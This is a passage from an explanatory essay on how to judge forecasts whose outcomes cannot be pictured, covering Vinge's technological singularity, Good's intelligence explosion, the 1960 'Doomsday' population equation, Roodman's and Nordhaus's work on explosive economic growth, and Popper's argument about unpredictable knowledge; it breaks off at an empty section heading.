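# Forecasts That Lead Beyond Imagination, and How to Judge Them

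## What it means for a forecast to lead beyond imagination

Some forecasts follow a trend to a point past which nobody can say what the world would be like. A standard example comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, had begun to find that their "most diligent extrapolations resulted in the unknowable", and that it would arrive soon. Earlier authors could put the unknowable millions of years away. By 1993, Vinge thought, even an empire confined to the planets of one solar system belonged to a time after the human era.

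A reader who meets such a forecast has to decide whether the missing description of the outcome is a reason to disbelieve the forecast, a reason to take it more seriously, or neither. This is a problem in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with what people have grounds to believe, and it comes up in demography and physics as well as in writing about machines. Vinge's essay is a convenient example because he dated his forecast, gave his reasons and admitted where he could no longer describe what would happen.

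### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which an equation gives an infinite or undefined value. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes it as the point where a graph veers off towards infinity and stops giving physically meaningful results. An equation that researchers fitted in 1960 to world population has such a point.

One early use of "singularity" to describe human history goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam gave no date and was paraphrasing, so the wording may be his own.

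"Essential singularity" has an exact mathematical meaning that both men knew. Near a pole, a simpler kind of singularity, a function grows without bound, but near an essential singularity it comes arbitrarily close to every number, so it has no limit, not even an infinite one. Taken literally, the phrase would mean that history stops tending toward any particular outcome, which is a different claim from history moving very fast. The phrase may also have been a joke, since Ulam mentions that von Neumann liked to make ironic comments about history in mathematical terms.

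The remark is weak evidence. According to Ulam, von Neumann guessed amazingly well about the events leading to the Second World War and about the war itself. Afterwards he thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, but it did not come. He was more sober in a 1955 magazine article, excerpted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, where he wrote that even smaller technological changes than those then coming profoundly transform political and social relationships.

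The British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good said that this "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. That is too strong, because an explosion needs the designers' ability to grow faster than the difficulty of the next design, and the definition doesn't guarantee that. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, which nobody did, and that it would "transform society in an unimaginable way".

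Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The earliest printed use in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* is from his January 1983 magazine piece, which compared the transition to the impenetrable centre of a black hole. In his 1993 essay, he defined it as the point at which people must throw out their old models and "a new reality rules", and he gave its cause as the creation of intelligence greater than human. In a 2001 interview that the dictionary quotes, he said this cause distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, who had also expected an unknowable situation, but from the advance of technology in general.

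The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that artificial intelligence enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Anyone can keep postponing a forecast of "within thirty years", so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

It is less settled how unknowable the world would then be, and Vinge's own descriptions differ. Vinge (2005) told a conference of computing professionals that nothing need become infinite at a technological singularity and that what follows is "less knowable" than earlier advances were. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, called events beyond it "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". The first claim is a matter of degree, so a person could accept it and still expect to predict a good deal, which the second claim rules out.

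### Four meanings of "unimaginable"

People call an outcome unimaginable when they can't picture it, when they don't know how it could come about, when it contradicts something they know, or when it merely seems strange. This ambiguity is part of the trouble, because an objection that works in one of these cases can be worthless in another.

The flatworm comparison is about being unable to picture what will happen. Vinge's answer is too, when he asks himself what would happen a month or two after the event and says he has "only analogies to point to". A person can be nearly certain that something will occur without being able to picture it, just as someone holding a sealed envelope may be sure it contains a letter but have no idea what is written in it.

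People may find an outcome easy to picture without knowing how to reach it, as with a cure for every cancer. Good said outright that he would suggest no blueprint for his machine. The futurist Jamais Cascio (2009), in *Singularity Scenarios*, thinks machine intelligence is very likely possible but a much harder problem than enthusiasts suppose. The human brain is the only known case of a mind arising from a physical structure, and nobody is sure how it happens there. This ignorance bears on when machine intelligence will arrive, and perhaps on whether it will, but not on how well anyone could describe the world afterwards.

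The most serious charge is that a forecast contradicts a known fact. Travel faster than light is easy to picture, since films often show it, but it conflicts with the theory of relativity as physicists understand it. The futures that Vinge sketched in 2007 all assume that nobody ever invents it. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle made the corresponding charge against thinking machines. Penrose argued that no computation can reproduce human understanding, and Searle argued that running a program is not enough to produce any. Vinge did not accept their arguments, but he called them widely respected and granted that if either is valid, there might never be a singularity. A critic who makes this kind of charge has to name the known fact and show how the forecast conflicts with it, not just report being unable to imagine it.

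A forecast can also seem beyond imagination because it is strange, which is often what people mean when they have imagined something well enough and recoiled. Towards the end of his essay, Vinge considers minds that copy and merge pieces of themselves and communicate far faster than speech. He says that thinking about this begins to show how "essentially strange and different" the new era will be, but he has just described some of it. His description is strange because it differs from what his readers are used to, and how much it differs depends on the reader and the decade.

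The four can vary independently. Faster-than-light travel is familiar and easy to picture, but it has no known route and contradicts accepted physics. Vinge's singularity, as he saw it in 1993, was very strange and could hardly be pictured, but it had several rough routes, and people disputed whether it contradicted accepted knowledge.

### Approach and aftermath

Any forecast of this kind can be divided into two parts. The *approach* is the part the forecaster can still describe: a trend, its cause, and its continuation up to some threshold. The *aftermath* is whatever the forecaster claims or implies about the world past that threshold, where they can no longer describe what happens.

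Most of the evidence in Vinge's essay belongs to the approach. Computer hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades. He named four ways to superhuman intelligence, and three of them depended largely on that curve: computers that become intelligent themselves, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, and interfaces so close that user and machine count as one superhuman mind. The remaining way was biological improvement of the human brain. He expected visible signs as the threshold came nearer, with automation taking over higher and higher kinds of work and radical ideas becoming commonplace sooner. When he started writing, he said, an idea took decades to percolate into the culture, and now it seemed to take eighteen months. (He added that he might just be losing his imagination with age.)

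All of this is ordinary forecasting and open to doubt, and he raised some doubts himself. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted an estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe. If so, the machines of the day might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. He also listed the signs he would expect to see if he was wrong.

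The threshold is the first intelligence greater than human. Beyond it, Vinge's essay turns to comparisons with the rise of humankind and with the ways people treat animals. He still holds that nobody could confine such a mind for long and that human extinction is one possibility, and he expects progress to run much faster. This last claim fits awkwardly with the idea of a threshold, because the runaway happens after it and yet he describes its speed with some confidence. A forecaster can be unable to imagine most of an aftermath and still be confident about a few of its features.

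Vinge later drew much the same line in the slides for his 2005 talk. One set of notes covered software near the singularity, with fairly definite expectations about large data systems and biological models of problem solving. Another set covered software after the singularity. He put a question mark in that heading, compared himself to a tadpole speculating on wetlands management, and warned that speculation here passes from futurology into fantasy. Cascio likewise divides his disagreements with the enthusiasts into those about what comes before a singularity and those about what comes after.

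The cut matters because the two parts have separate probabilities. Let T be the event that the world crosses the threshold and W some particular state of the world afterwards. Then

P(T and W) = P(T) × P(W given T).

Suppose someone gives T a probability of 30 per cent, and W a probability of 50 per cent if T happens. T and W together then get 15 per cent. If this person loses all confidence in the description W, the 15 per cent has to change but the 30 per cent does not. Similarly, a smooth hardware curve may raise P(T) without changing P(W given T). The exception is when crossing the threshold would have to bring about something impossible. Nobody will then cross it, so a contradiction in the account of the aftermath also counts against T. No other fault in that account counts against T so directly.

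### Two reactions, and a rule for comparing them

A reader might discount a forecast whose outcome the forecaster cannot describe. The forecaster may not understand his subject, and the trend will probably end before it gets that far. Platt's reminder that people have made similar claims for thirty years adds to this doubt. Another reader might take the forecast seriously, because people should expect to be unable to imagine what follows a real break in history.

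"Take seriously" is ambiguous, however. It can mean giving the forecast a higher probability, or it can mean giving it time, money and thought. Good shows how far the two can separate. He borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested a value of a million Keyneses for the first ultraintelligent machine, "although the sign is uncertain": it might save the human race or make it redundant. With stakes of that size, a chance of one in a million multiplied by the value still comes to one whole Keynes, as a gain or as a loss. A person could think the machine very improbable and still want somebody to look into it. (Good himself thought it probable.)

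For the question of probability there is a standard tool, Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. A *prior* is the probability someone gives to a claim before counting the evidence in question. *Odds* are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable an observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule is then

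new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that his neighbour is away this week, which is odds of 1 to 4. At nine in the evening he sees that her windows are dark. He would expect dark windows nine times in ten if she is away, and three times in ten if she isn't, since she may be asleep or out to dinner. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3, so the new odds are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent. That is more than double the original probability, but she is still more likely not to be away. If the whole street has lost power, her windows would be dark either way, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20 per cent.

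Good's paper uses the logarithm of this ratio, which he called the weight of evidence. In that form the evidence is added to the prior instead of multiplying it. He also saw that a prior of zero stays at zero whatever anyone multiplies it by. According to Gizmodo, Good, who did not believe in God, therefore gave God's existence a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data if any arose.

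For the forecasts discussed here, the observation is that nobody can picture the aftermath. This is a reason to lower a forecast's probability only if it happens more often with false forecasts than with true ones, and a reason to raise it only if the opposite holds. If it happens about equally often with both, the odds don't change, as in the power cut example. A missing route, a contradiction and a feeling of strangeness each need their own likelihood ratio, and some may raise the probability while others lower it. The prior is also hard to estimate. Good, writing about how a machine might recall and recognise things, listed among the main problems "how to estimate the probabilities of events that have never occurred".

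## How growth curves arrive at infinite or absurd values

The approach part of a forecast often rests on a curve. A forecaster fits an equation to past figures and uses it to calculate values for later years. Nearly any growth curve gives absurd values if extended far enough, but some reach infinity on a definite date. The most famous of these dates is Friday, 13 November 2026, when the world's population was supposed to become infinite.

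### The population equation of 1960

The date comes from *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in *Science*. Heinz von Foerster was a cyberneticist, who studied feedback and control in machines and living things, and all three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They started from the usual account of a population in a limited environment. Each new arrival leaves less food and space for the others, so growth per head falls as the population rises, producing an S-shaped curve that climbs, slows and levels off. This account fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

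They thought humans might be different because humans communicate. Animals that can't communicate have to compete with each other, but people can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. More people could then bring better technology and living conditions, and the population's growth rate per person would rise as the population grew.

Let N be the number of people and t the time in years. In ordinary exponential growth, each person adds the same amount per year on average, so dN/dt = aN with a constant a. Von Foerster and his colleagues let the growth per head rise with N as well:

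dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k).

To solve this, put everything containing N on one side, which gives N^(−1−1/k) dN = a dt. Integrating both sides gives −kN^(−1/k) = at + a constant. If T is the date at which the left side reaches zero, then N^(−1/k) = (a/k)(T − t), and so

N = K/(T − t)^k, where K = (k/a)^k.

As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks to zero and N grows without limit. In this pattern, called *hyperbolic growth*, the growth rate rises with size, so the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The assumption about growth per head produces the infinity for any positive k, and the population figures determine only the date.

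To find the date, the three collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They fitted the curve by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors, and left out the 1958 figure. They got a K of 1.79 × 10^11, a k of 0.990 and a T of 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The typical error was about 7 per cent, which is small for figures that go back two thousand years.

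Since k is almost 1, the equation roughly divides 179 billion by the number of years left. In 1960, with 67 years left, that gives about 2.7 billion people, or 2.8 billion with the exact exponent. The population therefore doubles whenever the time left halves. From 1960, the next doubling takes about 33 years, then 17, then 8, then 4, and the total never exceeds 67 years, however many doublings there are. (The paper states the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left, but its formula gives 0.50.) By contrast, an exponentially growing population has a fixed doubling time, so it becomes enormous but never infinite.

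The same curve can look harmless when it shows the land available per person instead of the number of people. The physicist Colin Keay plotted it this way in *Future Of The Human Race*, published in a New Zealand newspaper in October 1961. There were about 338 acres for each person at the time of Christ and 12 in 1961, and there would be about 5 at the end of the century. When population follows a hyperbola with k near 1, land per person falls in almost a straight line and reaches zero in 2026, the same year the population curve reaches infinity.

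A model that fits the middle of a record can fail at both ends. Von Foerster and colleagues also ran their equation backwards. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human being (N = 1) about 200 billion years ago. Astronomers then estimated that the universe was 24 billion years old. Von Foerster and colleagues explained that the assumption of communication loses its meaning so far back.

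They were partly joking. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and meant the equation as an attention-getting warning. According to the paper's subtitle, the number of people becomes infinite on that date only if growth keeps to the pattern of the previous two thousand years. But they did say, with "considerable confidence", that technology would keep feeding everybody for at least three more generations, so people would be squeezed to death rather than starve.

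### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

The equation can be checked against later estimates. The United Nations' figures for 1990 and 2026 come from Cohen's *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* (1992) and a German news report, WNOZ's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, which also gives the day in 1987 when the population passed five billion. The other figures come from the demographer Nathan Keyfitz's *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (1977) and three magazine and journal articles: Moffett's *Population Question Revisited* (1994), Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) and Dahl's *Population Equation* (2005).

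| Date | Equation (billions) | Estimate (billions) | Estimate from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 | Discover |
| March 1977 | 3.7 | 4.0 | Keyfitz |
| July 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | WNOZ |
| mid-1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | Cohen |
| mid-1994 | 5.7 | 5.6 | Moffett |
| July 1997 | 6.3 | 5.8 | Discover |
| September 2005 | 8.7 | 6.5 | Dahl |
| July 2026 | about 500 | 8.3 | WNOZ |

The real population was therefore slightly ahead of the curve for about thirty years, and the two were roughly level in the early 1990s. For the start of 2000, the equation gives 6.9 billion, but the true figure was between 5.8 billion (the 1997 population) and 6.5 billion (the 2005 population). For 2020, it gives 26.6 billion, more than three times the 2026 population. According to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), the United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, a number the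 equation passed around the beginning of 2009.

The paper started a long argument. In March 1961, *Science* printed eleven pages of letters and replies, catalogued as *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961). The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists the later exchanges in *Papers on World Population*. Demographers generally worked from fertility and mortality and expected growth to stabilize, while the natural scientists stressed communication between people and saw growth speeding up.

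In 1962, von Foerster and his colleagues published a reply called *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. In demography, a projection is a calculation of what follows if certain assumptions hold, and a forecast is a claim about what will happen. The 1960 subtitle is a projection, so slower growth later on doesn't refute it, because its assumption no longer holds. But people remembered the date, which sounds like a forecast.

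James Serrin asked *Is "Doomsday" on Target?* in *Science* in 1975, and Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* there in 1987. Umpleby's title was correct about the number of people, but growth had already fallen below the rate in the equation, which reaches infinity only because that rate keeps rising. The equation's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it was 1.7 per cent in 1968 and passed 2.1 per cent in 1979. Actual growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). Actual growth was therefore below the curve's from 1979 at the latest, and population stayed ahead of schedule for more than a decade after that only because of its earlier lead.

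Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021), in *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, date the turn in population growth to the mid-1960s, after some 12,000 years of acceleration. They connect it with four changes in women's lives. Medicine and sanitation had made childhood deaths rarer, so fewer births were needed. New contraceptives made it possible to have fewer children, paid work made frequent births harder to manage, and education gave women a reason to have children later. These changes came at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

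*Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* (2014) lists political violence, poverty, poor nutrition and infectious disease among the stresses that seem not to have slowed global population growth at all. Only falling fertility had begun to slow it.

A forecaster can always rescue the curve by moving the date. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the equation, shows the newer data leaving the original curve around 2000 and says that a doomsday in 2100 with a k of 1.17 also fits reasonably well. On that new curve, growth rises from 0.9 per cent a year in 1968 to 1.5 per cent in 2020, but actual growth fell from 2.1 per cent to about 1 per cent. A curve can fit the population figures fairly well and still be wrong about whether growth is speeding up or slowing down.

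### Why different curves fit the same past

Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth are closer relatives than they look. Lehman and colleagues get all of them from one equation,

(1/N) dN/dt = r + sN,

where r is the growth rate of a very small population and s is the effect that each additional member has on that rate. If s is zero, growth is exponential. If s is negative, every additional member slows growth a little and the curve levels off. If s is positive, every additional member speeds it up and the curve runs away to infinity. With r at zero and s positive, this is the 1960 equation with k equal to 1. On this account, the turn of the 1960s was a change in the sign of s.

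Suppose three towns each have 100 people and are now growing by 1 per cent a year. The first follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 400, the second grows exponentially, and the third follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity in year 100.

| Year | S-shaped | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 110 | 111 | 111 |
| 20 | 121 | 122 | 125 |
| 30 | 133 | 135 | 143 |
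| 90 | 210 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 331 | 739 | no value |

After twenty years, the largest town is only 3 per cent bigger than the smallest. If the census is off by 7 per cent, as the 1960 fit typically was, nobody can tell which town is on which curve. Seventy years later, one is nearly five times the size of another.

Two thousand years of population estimates are enough to rule out a single exponential, so von Foerster and his colleagues had discovered something real. But no record, however long, can distinguish a hyperbola from a curve that follows it until next year and then bends, because the two differ only in years that have no figures yet. Lehman and colleagues describe a model by Joel Cohen in which the population has a ceiling, but the ceiling rises faster than the population. Growth in this model can look like runaway growth for as long as the ceiling keeps rising.

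Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, made a similar correction after the fact. He added data from 1960 to 2010, found that the original equation no longer fit, and proposed equations that start with accelerating growth and end at a ceiling. These have five free parameters, while the 1960 fit had three. The extra parameters make it easier to fit a slowdown that has already happened, but they would have been hard to estimate in 1960, when the data showed no slowdown.

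People who assumed an S-shaped curve have a poor record too. The biologist Raymond Pearl and others kept predicting ceilings for the human population, and it passed each one. In 1977, Keyfitz found that opinion was divided between continued growth and a ceiling. At the rate of increase then, four billion people would become about 15 billion by 2050, but some thought the world had already reached its ceiling and that shortages would prevent any further rise. The population has more than doubled since then, and the United Nations expects it to stop growing well short of 15 billion.

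The better forecasts came from looking at what produces the growth. Demographers usually take the present population of each region, add the births and immigrants they expect, and subtract the deaths and emigrants. In 1997, Discover reported that Wolfgang Lutz, a demographer in Austria, thought the world's population might reach 10.6 billion in the next eighty years but would probably never double again. The United Nations now forecasts a peak very close to his figure. Both figures are forecasts, and the peak is still some sixty years away, but Lutz was clearly right that growth would keep slowing, which he could foresee from birth rates but not from the population total alone.

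### What an infinite value means

An infinite population is impossible, so the equation had to fail before 13 November 2026. It had to fail well before then, because by the middle of 2025 it required the population to double in nine months, which could not happen even if every woman in the world had a baby in that time. Keay noticed a form of this problem in 1961, when he pointed out that the theory leaves out the fifteen or twenty years between a person's birth and the birth of their children. He thought the delay would only postpone doomsday a little.

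The model must therefore fail by the date at which it reaches infinity, but it can fail much earlier. The growth rate began to fall about sixty years before that date, and the population dropped below the curve about thirty years before it. Someone who expected a great event in November 2026 would have misread the latest possible date for the model's failure as the date of an event.

It also doesn't show what the failure will look like. If somebody pushes a child on a swing exactly in time, a formula that leaves out friction predicts that the swing will go higher without limit. In reality, air resistance may hold the swing to a steady height, the chain may go slack, or the child may fall off. Nobody can predict from the formula which of these will happen, because it leaves out everything that determines the outcome.

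Roodman quotes a stronger interpretation from Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who study such curves and regard a mathematical singularity as the sign of an "abrupt change of regime", like water turning to steam. The population record supports this only in part. Population growth per head changed direction quite suddenly in the 1960s, but this happened decades before the predicted date, and most people alive at the time would not have noticed it. If a "change of regime" can be that quiet, the phrase is not a reason to expect an upheaval.

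### Roodman's model of world output

Population had stopped following its hyperbola by the time Roodman began studying the subject, but growth in the world economy had not slowed as much. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed, and wanted to know whether the long history of economic growth implied anything about the future.

He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His figures run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first figure is an estimated four million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard value for bare subsistence. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so up to then the series mainly records population. Its fit to a hyperbola therefore does not independently confirm what von Foerster and his colleagues had found.

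On a suitable graph, the figures for world output lie close to a straight line that reaches infinity in 2047. Along this line, output is $500 trillion in 2037 and more than $30 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Roodman did not want to rely on a smooth line, since history contains plagues, wars and inventions that might have come earlier or later. He therefore used stochastic calculus, the mathematics of quantities that vary randomly from moment to moment, which economists use to price options. In his model, growth can speed up as output rises, but random shocks push output up or down. A lucky shock has lasting effects because it makes the economy larger, and a larger economy tends to grow faster.

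After fitting the model to the historical figures, he simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE and another 10,000 starting in 2019. He varied the model's parameters slightly between simulations to allow for errors in the fit. Luck mattered a great deal. In a first batch of twenty simulations, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while others still had not by 5000 CE. The real series mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the large simulation, which is a good fit.

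Roodman had hoped that adding randomness to his model would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but it did not. When the model starts from 10,000 BCE, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 1527. With a 2019 start, the median is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of sixteen years either way, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69.

The 1 in 10^69 chance of no explosion assumes that the model is right, and Roodman notes that his simulations leave out any uncertainty about the model's structure. Even a 1 per cent chance that the equation has the wrong form would matter far more than 1 in 10^69. The sixteen years, and the five and a half years in the 1960 paper, also assume a type of curve, and measure only how precisely the data fix the date on that assumption.

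Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and checking at what percentile of the simulated figures the next real one fell. He repeated this for a series of dates. If the model were correct, the percentiles should have been spread evenly from 0 to 100. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so the industrial revolution was a bigger break than the model allows for. The four figures since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

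These low figures matter for the 2047 date. Calculated from its points for 2037 and 2046, the growth rate on Roodman's line is about 1.8 divided by the number of years left until 2047, or 6.4 per cent a year in 2019 and nearly 9 per cent in 2026. Actual world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a growth rate of under 4 per cent a year. Population growth also fell below its curve before total population did. Roodman thinks the same may be happening to output, but he points out that earlier slowdowns ended in a burst of innovation, and that it is hard to tell a permanent slowdown from a pause lasting a century.

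### Why the economy might follow such a curve

Roodman offers a reason to expect a fitted growth curve to continue, which the fit alone does not provide. In ordinary economic theory, production depends on inputs such as workers, machines, skills and technology. Technology differs from the other inputs because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Suppose an economy has one unit of each input and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it doubles its workers, machines and skills, which doubles output, and it also doubles its technology, which doubles output again, to four units. With four times as much to invest, it adds four units to each input in the next generation instead of one, so each goes from two to six. Tripling every input multiplies output by nine, to 36. The growth factor has risen from four to nine, and it keeps rising in later generations.

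The economist Robert Solow's influential growth model does not reach infinity in finite time, because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does. Solow joked about the difference between a quantity that will eventually exceed any bound and one that will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Roodman objects that a fixed rate is implausible because richer societies spend more on research. When he lets the economy invest in technology as it does in everything else, growth normally explodes under broadly plausible assumptions.

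However, the link in this loop from more output to more people is weak, and it broke in the 1960s. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that in the most plausible models, new ideas get harder to find, so the number of people looking for them must grow exponentially just to keep economic growth steady. Growth can accelerate if more output leads to more people, who have more ideas, but it can't do so by this route if richer people have fewer children. This would explain both trends described by Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*: world output accelerated over 10,000 years, while income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150.

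The disagreement is then about whether anything will take over the role population growth used to play. Roodman thinks artificial intelligence is the most plausible candidate, since it could supply the workers and inventors that human families no longer do. He may well be right, but his argument depends on what machines will be able to do, and the figures from 10,000 BCE onwards contain no information about that.

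Roodman doesn't believe in the infinity either. He points out that new inventions take time to spread, and that such delays are enough to prevent an infinite value, though output could still become enormous. He concludes that if the long-run pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion of some finite size, and that the human economy is unstable and might "spike or plunge". In a version of his model where production uses up natural resources, output follows much the same past path as in the other versions, but after exploding it collapses as the resources run out.

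An infinity in a fitted curve, though, is not enough to show instability. A hyperbola fit world population very well, but the population has neither spiked nor plunged since 1960. Its growth is slowing gradually towards a peak.

### Nordhaus's tests

If we can't tell from past figures which way a curve will turn, we can look for signs that should appear before growth explodes. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015; published in a journal in 2021) to assess the claim that rapid progress in computing and artificial intelligence will lead to ever faster economic growth.

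In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information and computing can replace other inputs. Suppose that computing grows by 20 per cent a year and everything else in the economy by 2 per cent. Overall growth is the average of the two, weighted by their shares of the value of output. If computing accounts for 5 per cent, the economy grows by 2.9 per cent a year. If it accounts for half, growth is 11 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is over 18. When computers substitute easily for workers and buildings, firms buy more and more computing as it gets cheaper, so its share rises and growth speeds up. When they don't, computing's share shrinks even as it becomes abundant, because production is limited by inputs that are still scarce, just as a bakery with unlimited computing power still needs flour and an oven.

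Nordhaus turned this into six tests, summarised in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Productivity growth, for instance, should accelerate as the economy approaches a singularity, but it has been slowing. The share of national income going to the owners of capital should approach 100 per cent, since machines would be doing nearly all the work, but wages still make up more than half of national income in rich countries. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near, meaning not before 2100.

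These tests improve on fitting a curve to total output because they test the mechanism that is supposed to cause the explosion. But they are less useful for ruling out a distant explosion than an early one. On a hyperbola like Roodman's, growth is about 18 per cent a year ten years before the explosion but only 3.6 per cent fifty years before it, which is close to what the world is used to. The slowing of productivity is stronger evidence against the forecast, since a hyperbola doesn't allow for it, but a slowdown can end. Nordhaus's data also predate the present generation of AI systems, so they can't show whether those systems have changed how easily computing replaces people.

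### What a curve alone can establish

The people who took the 1960 equation seriously agreed that something would have to stop the growth it predicted. Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to just over two children, and they mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one proposal. Keay reported that one school of thought expected a nuclear war to stop the growth. Others hoped for emigration into space, until the physicist Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, pointed out that 80,000 people would have to leave every day to keep the population constant.

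According to WNOZ, the world average fell from four children per woman in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, almost exactly the family size the 1960 paper called for. The paper had predicted that this would be "extraordinarily difficult" to bring about. China imposed strict limits on births, but fertility also fell in many countries that did not penalise large families.

The equation fitted all of these outcomes equally well, since none of them had happened yet. A reader in 1960 could safely have concluded that the old pattern of growth would end by 2026. Exponential growth must end too, but its equation gives no date. The reader would have had to study families to learn that the pattern would end with smaller families rather than with a war or a famine.

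## Why the aftermath cannot be described in advance, and what can still be predicted

New contraceptives helped to slow population growth in the 1960s, and nobody could have predicted them from a curve fitted to earlier centuries. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that forecasters will always miss some developments like this, because they can't use discoveries that nobody has made yet. If he was right, part of any aftermath can't be described in advance, but his argument doesn't show how much.

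### Popper on future knowledge

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper claimed to have refuted "historicism", his name for theories that find laws of history and use them to foretell its next stages. One of his main targets was Karl Marx, who expected capitalism to break down into socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through the argument in five steps:

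1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism, which aims at such a theory, collapses.

Popper thought the claim about scientific knowledge was convincing in itself, since "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the preface, illustrates this with the internet. If somebody in 1957 had had a clear idea of how the internet would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

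McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who expected a growing population to run out of food. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births. Marx had a further problem, because his own books added to what people knew. Capitalists could read about capitalism's weaknesses and act to correct them.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper made his premise true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows it now, but it doesn't follow that any such knowledge will exist. By the same reasoning, a professor could tell his students that they are bound to get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to.

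This is a good objection to Popper's claim that he had "strictly logical reasons", but it otherwise does little to weaken his argument. The same article grants that people have made an enormous number of discoveries that nobody anticipated, and will probably make more. So the premise is a well-supported generalisation rather than a logical truth, which is enough for most purposes.

The step from unpredictable knowledge to unpredictable history is weaker. If discoveries influence history, some of it will be unpredictable, but perhaps not all of it. As Mises Wire points out, Popper could be right that future knowledge is unpredictable, and a Marxist could still be right that capitalism is doomed whatever anyone discovers. Popper himself immediately limited his conclusion to developments that depend on the growth of knowledge. He still allowed predictions, such as those economists make, that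 certain things will happen under certain conditions. The demographer Lutz, for example, expected slower population growth without having to foresee any discovery.

Popper also claimed to have a formal proof, published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. The proof concerns self-prediction, so it leaves open whether a faster predictor could forecast a slower one from outside. But nobody is in that position relative to human society as a whole.

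Popper's argument therefore matters more when more of the outcome depends on discoveries. It matters little for forecasting the number of schoolchildren next year, most of whom are already alive, but a great deal for the aftermath Vinge had in mind, where minds greater than human make discoveries much faster than people do now.

### MacIntyre's wheel

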